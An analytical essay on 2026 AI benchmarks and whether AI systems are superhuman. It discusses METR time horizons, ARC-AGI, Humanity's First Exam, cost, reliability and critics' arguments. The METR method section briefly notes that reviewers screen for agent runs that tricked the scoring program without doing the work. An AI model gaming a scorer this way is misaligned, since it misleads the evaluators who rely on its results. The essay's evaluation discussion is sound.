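Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions that are easy for people. Researchers at Google began with embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same types. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

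The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They also wrote variations on each question and removed any that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. This left 136 groups of four similar questions, or 544 in total.

The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. That is surprisingly high for questions chosen because models failed them, but the filter was weak. If each of the five models used to choose the questions gets a question wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is 64%. Almost all of the 18 models were also newer than those five.

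People averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on the full set, even though the test was built from questions that models fail and people pass. The people worked with pen and paper but no calculators, and the models had no tools.

Even the 90.8% is probably a little high. The human score was 80.3% before the researchers dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Some of those questions may have been hard, but people had also just made mistakes on some of them. Selecting questions that people happened to get right raises the human score, which is the 50-question example in reverse. A new group of people would probably do slightly worse.

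Models score lower when they have to be consistent. The researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, compared with 93.4% on single tries.

Nobody gave people the same consistency test. If people's mistakes were random, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time. If people always missed the same questions and never slipped on the others, the figure would stay at about 91%. The real figure is somewhere in between, so we can't tell from the 86% whether the best models are more or less consistent than people.

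Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but the models were also weaker at vision. On the original questions, the 18 models averaged 98% in mathematics and following procedures, and 83% in vision. On the larger set of candidate questions, people scored higher in vision (84%) than in mathematics and following procedures (76%).

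Dropping questions because people miss them tends to remove the ones where models have the biggest advantage. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do better on the ones people found harder (a correlation of −0.64 between difficulty for people and difficulty for models). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions aren't a uniform sample of what people ask every day.

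### How much of the work is in the gap

If people reliably answer a sound question that an AI reliably misses, the AI is not better than people at everything. It could still be better at most things, even if it misses a thousand such questions, because they might all test one skill, such as reading clocks.

To work out how large a gap is, readers need to know how many questions the test's makers discarded. In the invented example, a reader who knew about the other 950 questions could calculate that the model got 95% of the whole set right. None of the headline scores from these three tests takes the discarded questions into account. Even a full count would cover only the questions people submitted, which aren't a representative sample because they were written to catch an AI out.

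A high score has the same limitation. Astra's 99.9% shows that it has closed the gap on short puzzle games with fixed rules, but not how many other gaps have closed. ARC Prize itself warns that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Tests based on real work are a better guide to the size of the gap between AI and people, and scores on them have also risen quickly. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, compared with 15.8% for Fable 5 in July. Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects, but this increase is more informative about paid work than the much larger one on Humanity's Last Exam.

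### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by switching to a harder test whenever AI passes the one they had cited. ARC Prize's tests look like a good example, because each has reached saturation, the point at which top systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

| Test | Introduced | Early result | Later result |
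|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% for the winner of that year's contest | 92.5% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 99.9% in September 2026 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports the 87.5% score for a version of o3 that used 172 times as much computing power as the version that scored 75.7%.

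ARC Prize replies that none of these tests was ever a definition of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it uses each test to look for places where AI still falls short. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

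I think this reply is right but incomplete. A medical student has to pass anatomy to become a doctor, but passing it isn't enough. Still, passing a test that any AGI would pass is some evidence that a system is AGI. Suppose a sceptic gives a system a 30% chance of being AGI and thinks half of the systems that aren't AGI would also pass the test. If the system fails, the sceptic's estimate should fall to zero. If it passes, the estimate should rise to 46% (0.3 ÷ 0.65). Anyone who took the scores of under 1% in March as evidence that AGI was far away should have become noticeably less sure of that in September.

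ARC Prize partly changed its mind. It called Astra a "step-function change" and admitted that it had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI systems.

The complaint is more justified when a new test changes which people AI has to beat. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement for its next benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues expect that the "basic" skills people demand of AI will eventually include mathematics and programming problems that are difficult for humans. In the University of Sydney article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says the essence of humanity is the ability to "tackle previously unimaginable questions". It is reasonable to want all of these from AI, but most of the members of the public who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline would probably fail such tests, so an AI that also failed them could still be better than most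 people at most tasks.

ARC Prize's method also suits its definition of AGI much better than it suits a claim about most tasks. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a person can, one lasting gap shows that it hasn't arrived, so it makes sense to keep looking for one. But that search will keep succeeding as long as people are better than AI at anything, even if AI is ahead on 99% of tasks.

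## Reliability, time and cost as part of the standard

Counting the tasks that AI can do leaves out how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much it costs. Someone who says an AI "can" do a task may mean that it has done the task once, usually succeeds or never fails.

### Once, on average or every time

Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and it makes four independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Three people could therefore report 99%, 70% and 24% for the same AI, depending on what they count as success.

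The three figures would be identical if the AI always solved the same 70% of tasks and never solved the rest. Real systems are only partly consistent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore do about two thirds of these tasks at least once but only one third every time. Even "always" slightly overstates its reliability, because METR runs each task six times, and an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has a 26% chance of succeeding on all six.

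One success is enough when failures are easy to find and discard. If a computer can check every step of a proof, a mathematician loses little when an AI fails 999 times before succeeding. Average performance matters more for drafting routine emails, while payroll software has to be right every month. Models do worse when they have to be right every time. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models each scored at least 96% on single tries, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly every time.

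Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no way to recover from a mistake, will finish a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. If it caught and repaired four out of every five mistakes, it would finish 82% of the time with the same 99% accuracy.

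### How METR measures a time horizon

METR summarises an agent's success on tasks of different lengths as a time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, which takes four steps to calculate.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
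2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and computing. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

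Here, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, so it doesn't give an agent a 1,000-hour horizon.

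### From 50% to 80%, and beyond

According to *tdko's shortform*, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. On a one-hour programming task, GPT-5 would meet the 50% standard but not the 80% one.

If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant per minute, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The table extends both calculations to stricter standards. The last two rows are extrapolations, not METR's measurements.

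| Success rate required | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | With a constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The horizon shrinks faster than it would under a constant risk, probably because some short tasks are hard for GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to their length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent could only just reach 99%.

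The 80% figure is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If an agent's success rate hardly changes over that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% point a long way. GPT-5's 80% point falls within that range.

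Press accounts of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon conflict. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article, gives 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%, but names no source. METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also about 12 hours, so the article may have confused the two models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be roughly three times as long. The GPT-5 figures are a safer illustration of how much the required success rate matters, though the model is old.

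### METR's findings in November 2026

In METR's latest results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

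They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is much better evidence of superhuman performance than the 27-hour horizon. A horizon alone doesn't show whether an AI outperforms people, because it reflects the AI's success rate but not theirs. The professionals whose times set the task lengths sometimes failed, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of the average. An AI that completes half of the 27-hour tasks could therefore succeed more or less often than those professionals.

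Results were worse on tasks that require judgment, though Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

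The best models have become difficult to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

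In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. But METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

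Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people do each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that defeat some people are longer than the successful times suggest.

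A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. Fithian estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What a human hour means

METR's professionals are skilled but new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

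Suppose a newcomer takes four hours to fix a bug, including three and a half spent learning how the program works, while the programmer who maintains it would take half an hour. An AI that fixes the bug in one hour is four times as fast as the newcomer but half as fast as the maintainer. The first comparison is relevant to a company choosing between the AI and a freelancer new to the program, and the second to a company thinking of replacing the maintainer.

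The maintainer's advantage should matter less for a small, self-contained program, where there is little to know in advance, than for an old system full of undocumented exceptions. Many programmers work on old systems like this.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored this way. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. An agent's code might pass every automatic test, for example, but be too badly organised for any colleague to accept.

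Horizons may be far shorter on companies' own work than in METR-style estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam's comparison infers the METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Part may also come from differences in how the companies and METR define a task and a success. But these are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks could have a horizon of minutes on some other kind of work.

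### High scores at high prices

A high score can also be expensive to achieve. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary adults average about 64%, but it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to produce an answer. Across 100 puzzles, it used 5.7 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with around $5 for a person to solve one.

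Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of a correct answer, which was about $3,400 for o3 and $8 for a person. Although o3's score was superhuman compared with ordinary adults, each correct answer cost more than 400 times as much as a person's.

Most of that money went toward the last few points of the score. The cheaper version of o3, which scored 75.7%, made only about six tries per puzzle. At the same price per unit of computing, that comes to roughly $17 per puzzle, so o3 could beat the average adult at a few times the adult's cost. The $3,000 figure was a good reason not to use o3 for solving puzzles, but it didn't justify dismissing the result.

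By 2026, though, AI was often cheaper than human work. Astra did research calculations in physics for under $3 each on average, one of which had taken an expert about a day. If the expert's time were worth $100 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost more than 250 times Astra's average per calculation.

A model's price per token doesn't reliably indicate what it costs to complete a task. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used a third as many tokens on the Artificial Analysis coding index, so the two models cost about the same per task. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5's score at less than half the cost.

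An hourly rate can mislead in the same way. Latent.Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access to Astra, described Astra as an automated AI engineer for under $6 an hour. A human engineer costs far more, but the lower rate saves money only if Astra's work is usable, and someone has to check whether it is.

Checking the answer is often the most time-consuming part of using an AI. If a person would need T hours to do a task, and the AI succeeds with probability p, trying the AI first saves time on average only if checking its answer takes less than p × T hours. This assumes that the check catches every error and that the person starts again after a failure. For a four-hour task, checking must take less than two hours if the AI succeeds half the time, and less than 3.2 hours if it succeeds 80% of the time.

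A 50% success rate can therefore be very useful for code with good automatic tests, but it is nearly useless for legal research if the only way to check that the AI missed nothing is to redo the research. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that users need higher success rates when results are hard to verify or failures have serious consequences. Disagreement over whether to require 50% or 99% may come from people having different tasks in mind.

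### Speed, copies and tools

Whether an AI or a person does better can depend on the deadline. Suppose an AI's report scores 60 points after an hour and 65 after a day, while a person's scores 30 after an hour and 80 after a day. The AI is better if the client needs the report within an hour, and the person is better if the client can wait a day. A test with a single time limit would show only one of these results.

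When copies of an AI system work in parallel, the time a task takes can mean either the elapsed time or the total time all the copies ran. It took 1,000 Claude agents 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check, for a total of 30,000 hours, about as long as one person works in 15 years. Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for the result, but the total is closer to what someone has to pay for.

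Running more copies of an AI system helps most when the work divides easily. A thousand agents can each check a different contract, but they can't finish a debugging job a thousand times sooner if every fix reveals the next problem. METR deliberately chooses long tasks that are hard to divide, so its time horizons don't measure how much work a large team of agents can complete.

Tools belong in the comparison because they can change the result as much as a new model does. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents, which removes one source of unfairness. But the same tools may not be equally useful to both. A programmer might be much faster with a familiar editor than with the text-only command line that suits a language model very well.

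### Should the budgets be equal?

Equal budgets make it easier to tell ability from spending, because comparing a machine that gets many tries with a person who gets one partly measures the value of the extra tries. When o3 made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, it was compared with one person making an ordinary attempt. If 1,024 people had tried the same puzzle and submitted their most common answer, they would probably have done much better than 64%, since a large crowd is nearly always right on any puzzle that most of its members can solve.

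Budgets can be equal in one respect and very unequal in another. If both sides get an hour, the AI can use as many processors as its owner can afford. A budget of $5 each would have bought o3 one or two of its 1,024 tries, but would buy many more after a price cut. A price cut could therefore make an AI superhuman under an equal-money rule without any change in its abilities. Preparation is even harder to equalise, since people spend years at school, and developers spread the cost of training a model over all its users.

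Equal budgets can also remove the advantages that make AI worth using. A client with 10,000 contracts to review by Friday benefits from an AI's speed and from running many copies of it. Slowing the AI to a lawyer's pace would make the test fairer but less useful to the client. Equal conditions can remove people's advantages too. An employee can normally ask a colleague what an instruction meant, and a test that forbids this to keep conditions equal leaves out part of how people succeed.

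Tests of claims about ability should match the conditions for people and AI systems as far as possible, and report scores at several budgets to show whether either is still improving when the test stops. For claims about replacing workers, people and AI systems should each use the resources they normally would, and the test should report the cost of acceptable work, including the time people spend checking and repairing it. Cost can make a slightly worse AI the better choice, or a slightly better one too expensive to use.

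## The arguments for and against calling 2026 systems superhuman

People who accept the same test results still disagree about whether the AI systems of 2026 are superhuman. Supporters of the label usually cite how many fields the systems cover or how quickly the remaining gaps are closing. The usual objections are that the systems can't finish some whole jobs, that the scores may not measure what they seem to, or that the results depend on the kinds of task researchers choose to test.

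### More fields than any one person

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The argument has four premises when extended to superhuman AI.

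1. People count as generally intelligent although nobody is perfect or good at everything.
2. Machines should have to meet the same standard, on the same kind of evidence.
3. Current systems perform well in more fields than any person does.
4. A system that performs well in more fields than any person is better than people at most tasks.

Chen and colleagues defend the first two claims and much of the third, but not the fourth. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think current models have reached the second tier, and they call only the third "superhuman".

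The first premise is true, but people tolerate some gaps in ability more than others. A law firm doesn't mind if a lawyer can't read an X-ray, but it would object if the lawyer forgot what a client said yesterday.

The third premise is well supported for work done in text. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, in addition to its results in mathematics and physics. No physicist is likely to match all three. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks models have this breadth because predicting the next word in any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt almost anything. In people, by contrast, language is a separate ability, and some who lose it to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

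The fourth premise holds if the system is compared with one person working alone across every field, and if the task mix gives each field of text-based work the same weight. It fails if the system is compared with each field's own practitioners, as in the example of the Norwegian contracts. The comparison with practitioners is more useful to a company that needs a tax adviser, since it gains little from one who also knows neuroscience.

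### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Several critics reject the second premise. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Engineers built the models and know that, in general terms, they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence, and would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism couldn't fully explain what a system does.

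That requirement is too strict. Every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so no machine could meet it, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. By the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that people count as intelligent by definition, because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the requirement is no longer about evidence.

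The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could produce the right answer to any typed question, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that it matters how an answer was produced. Similarly, someone who knows that a shop sells convincing fake fruit should stop judging its fruit by a quick look.

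Both objections are about whether the systems are intelligent, but the claim is about how well they perform on most tasks. A look-up table that answered legal questions better than lawyers would be superhuman at that task, just as Deep Blue was at chess. How a system works matters when someone uses its results to predict how it will do on untested tasks.

Other replies are about the task mix. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then dismiss the requirement for a body as bias towards humans. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case is a good reason to leave movement out of a definition of intelligence, but if "almost all cognitive tasks" includes guiding one's hands through a repair, leaving movement out changes the list of tasks.

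Autonomy raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle could well be intelligent, but many jobs include noticing problems nobody has asked about.

The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This answer works well for skills a model already has, but a slow learner is at a disadvantage in a job where the rules change every month. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, objects mainly to the question itself, and reasonably so, because the answer depends on which abilities are included.

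### Gaps that close within months

The argument from recent progress also has four premises.

1. Once researchers measure a gap between AI and people, AI closes it within months.
2. The remaining gaps are like the ones that have already closed.
3. So AI will soon be ahead on most tasks.
4. A system that will soon be ahead can be called superhuman now.

The comparison group here is whoever set the human baseline for each test, from ordinary adults to specialists. The task mix is every task researchers have turned into a benchmark, with each benchmark counted once.

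*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) reviews the cases in which AI has overtaken experts, giving more weight to results checked by someone other than the developer.

| Test | Experts | AI | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 65% | 39% in 2023, 87.7% in December 2024 | An audit found most questions in one subset valid |
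| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard | 28 of 42 points in 2024, 35 (gold) in 2025 | Officials certified the 2025 result |
| Diagnosing 304 published medical cases | 20% | 80% to 85.5% | None; Microsoft-affiliated researchers ran the test |

The medical result is the weakest of the three, although it looks the most impressive. The cases were unusually difficult, and the 21 physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to use a search engine or ask a colleague. The olympiad result is much stronger because the problems were new and the AI worked within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had needed days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language for them.

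Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching experts in one to two years, which is slower than "within months". They also say people keep a clear lead in long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from little data, and physical work.

Some of that list was out of date when the review appeared. Its main evidence on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-2, where AI systems scored under 5% at the 2025 release and people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. By July 2026 the best AI score was 92.5%. The review also reports that professionals still won most GDPval comparisons, but GPT-5.5 had reached a win-or-tie rate of 85% in April. The first premise deserves to be taken seriously because even a careful review listed a gap as lasting in the month it closed.

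Some gaps between AI systems and people take more than a year to close, however. AI systems went from 13.3% to 66.7% on reading clocks in a year, but people were still far ahead. Progress can also be large on one test and absent on another. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points on its Intelligence Index when Astra came out.

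The second premise is the hardest to check. Developers can train models to close gaps that benchmarks have exposed, but they can't target gaps that nobody has measured, so the closed gaps are not a random sample of all gaps. Task length may also matter. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks that Margondai and colleagues discuss, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are old, and METR has since found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, so this gap may have narrowed too.

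The fourth premise is false because a forecast isn't a result. The Remote Labor Index shows how much the date can matter. Its best automation rate rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November, so the odds of success multiplied by about 3.75 in four months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the automation rate would pass 50% about a month later and 90% around the middle of 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and changes in software and budgets caused part of the earlier growth on this index. But even if the forecast is right, Fable 5.2 failed most of the projects in 2026.

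### When one weak part spoils the job

Critics who look at whole jobs argue as follows.

1. A job has several essential parts, and the work is usable only if all of them are good enough.
2. Current systems are well below standard on at least one essential part of most jobs.
3. So current systems can't do most jobs, however high their average scores are.

The comparison group is practitioners doing their own jobs. The task mix consists of whole jobs rather than the separate tasks within them, and each job is weighted by how many people do it.

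The first premise applies to people too. Suppose a job has ten independent parts. A practitioner gets each part right 95% of the time, while an AI gets each of nine parts right 99% of the time but the tenth only half the time.

| | Nine of the parts | Tenth part | Whole job right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 95% each | 95% | 60% |
| AI | 99% each | 50% | 46% |
| AI after an improvement | 99% each | 70% | 64% |

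The AI is better than the practitioner at nine of the ten parts but finishes fewer jobs correctly. This supports the critics' point that an AI can be superhuman at most tasks and still worse at the job. The last row gives them less support, because once the AI gets the tenth part right 70% of the time, it does the whole job better than the practitioner, although it is still much worse at that part. An employer who waits for AI to reach human level on every part could therefore wait too long.

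The evidence for the second premise is fairly good, though it covers few occupations. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard for its employees. The best models passed only a small share of the tax assignments in DAYJOB. Margondai and colleagues add two older tests. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks without help. In Vending-Bench, a simple business simulation, every model had some runs in which it failed and couldn't recover. These two results date from 2024 and 2025, so they are much weaker evidence about Astra or Fable 5.2.

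Some critics also cite economic evidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of another reply in *Nature*. It cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of companies report meaningful returns. These figures are weak evidence of what AI systems can do, because a company can get nothing out of a very capable system if its records are on paper or its managers don't trust the system.

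The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call obstacles of this second kind "bottlenecks". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. AI could then be far better than any chemist at finding drugs, but patients would hardly notice for a long time.

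### What a high score stands for

A third group of critics doubts that test scores mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

1. A test result supports a claim about other tasks only if the test measures an ability that those tasks also need.
2. People who do well on a test usually have the related abilities, but machines often don't.
3. So an AI's lead over people on a test doesn't show that it leads on tasks outside the test.

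This argument works against any comparison group. It is about a task mix much wider than the tests, and especially about unfamiliar tasks.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate the second premise with pigeons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. A human who could do this would understand what a person is, but the pigeons' success doesn't show that they had this understanding. The paper also describes a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. Whether the models matched people therefore depends on whether the scoring rule gives credit for withholding judgement.

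More direct evidence comes from tests that models can pass by a shortcut. On SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, Margondai and colleagues report that models could often name the faulty file from the bug description alone. They were much worse at this with software outside the benchmark, so they had probably memorised parts of the benchmark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that models stayed accurate on medical tests even when key information was missing from the question, so the models probably don't use that information when it is there.

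*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an older case. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's validation but far worse in hospitals. The tool was a narrow prediction program, so the case is better evidence about testing in general than about language models.

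Memorisation can't explain every high score, since models have done well on new olympiad problems, private puzzle games and unpublished physics calculations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down AI's solutions to open mathematics problems as fast recombination of existing techniques, and note that some of the problems were obscure. That was fair to the results they discussed, but in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

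The argument also doesn't weaken claims about the test itself, such as the claim that Astra beats the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Tests made from real work need less extrapolation than puzzles do, since their tasks are close to the ones in the claim. The critics' case is much stronger when someone generalizes from a puzzle or an exam to "most tasks". In Information Age, the evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson makes this complaint about Astra's launch, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh adds that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

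### Checkable work and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues have a different complaint, about which tasks researchers test.

1. Most tests measure AI on tasks where success is easy to verify.
2. AI does much better on those tasks than on open-ended ones, and the difference is growing.
3. A large part of the work people do is open-ended.
4. So the test record makes AI look better, compared with people, than it is.

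They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and mention that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Their argument is mainly about whether AI can automate AI research, so it compares AI with expert researchers on a task mix of long, messy projects. Applying the argument to all work requires the third premise, which they don't try to measure.

The first premise is right about tests of automated AI research, the field the argument addresses. It is less true of tests of paid work such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where experts judge the results.

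For the second premise, Kapoor and colleagues cite their own evaluation, in which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that AI agents had written. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering, so the papers failed because of the research, not the code. But the study covered only two research questions, and a single evaluation can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. METR found some improvement on hard-to-score tasks, and the recent rise on the Remote Labor Index came from work that people judged by eye and ear. The gap could still be growing if AI is improving even faster on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly, which should eventually settle whether it is.

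AI also trails the best human work on some tasks that are easy to check. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested agents on designing machine-learning methods for six tasks, such as recognising emotions in text and forecasting the weather, all of which a program can score. The agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of 72 trials. Eight of those ten were on the emotion task, and on three of the six tasks no agent succeeded. However, the agents were compared with the best methods that researchers had found, so an agent could fall short on all six tasks and still do better than most people who work in machine learning.

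### Tests that researchers proposed before 2026

Evaluators can avoid choosing a convenient test after seeing the results by using tests proposed earlier. The AGI Society did this for Astra in September 2026, with tests dating back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. It concluded that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

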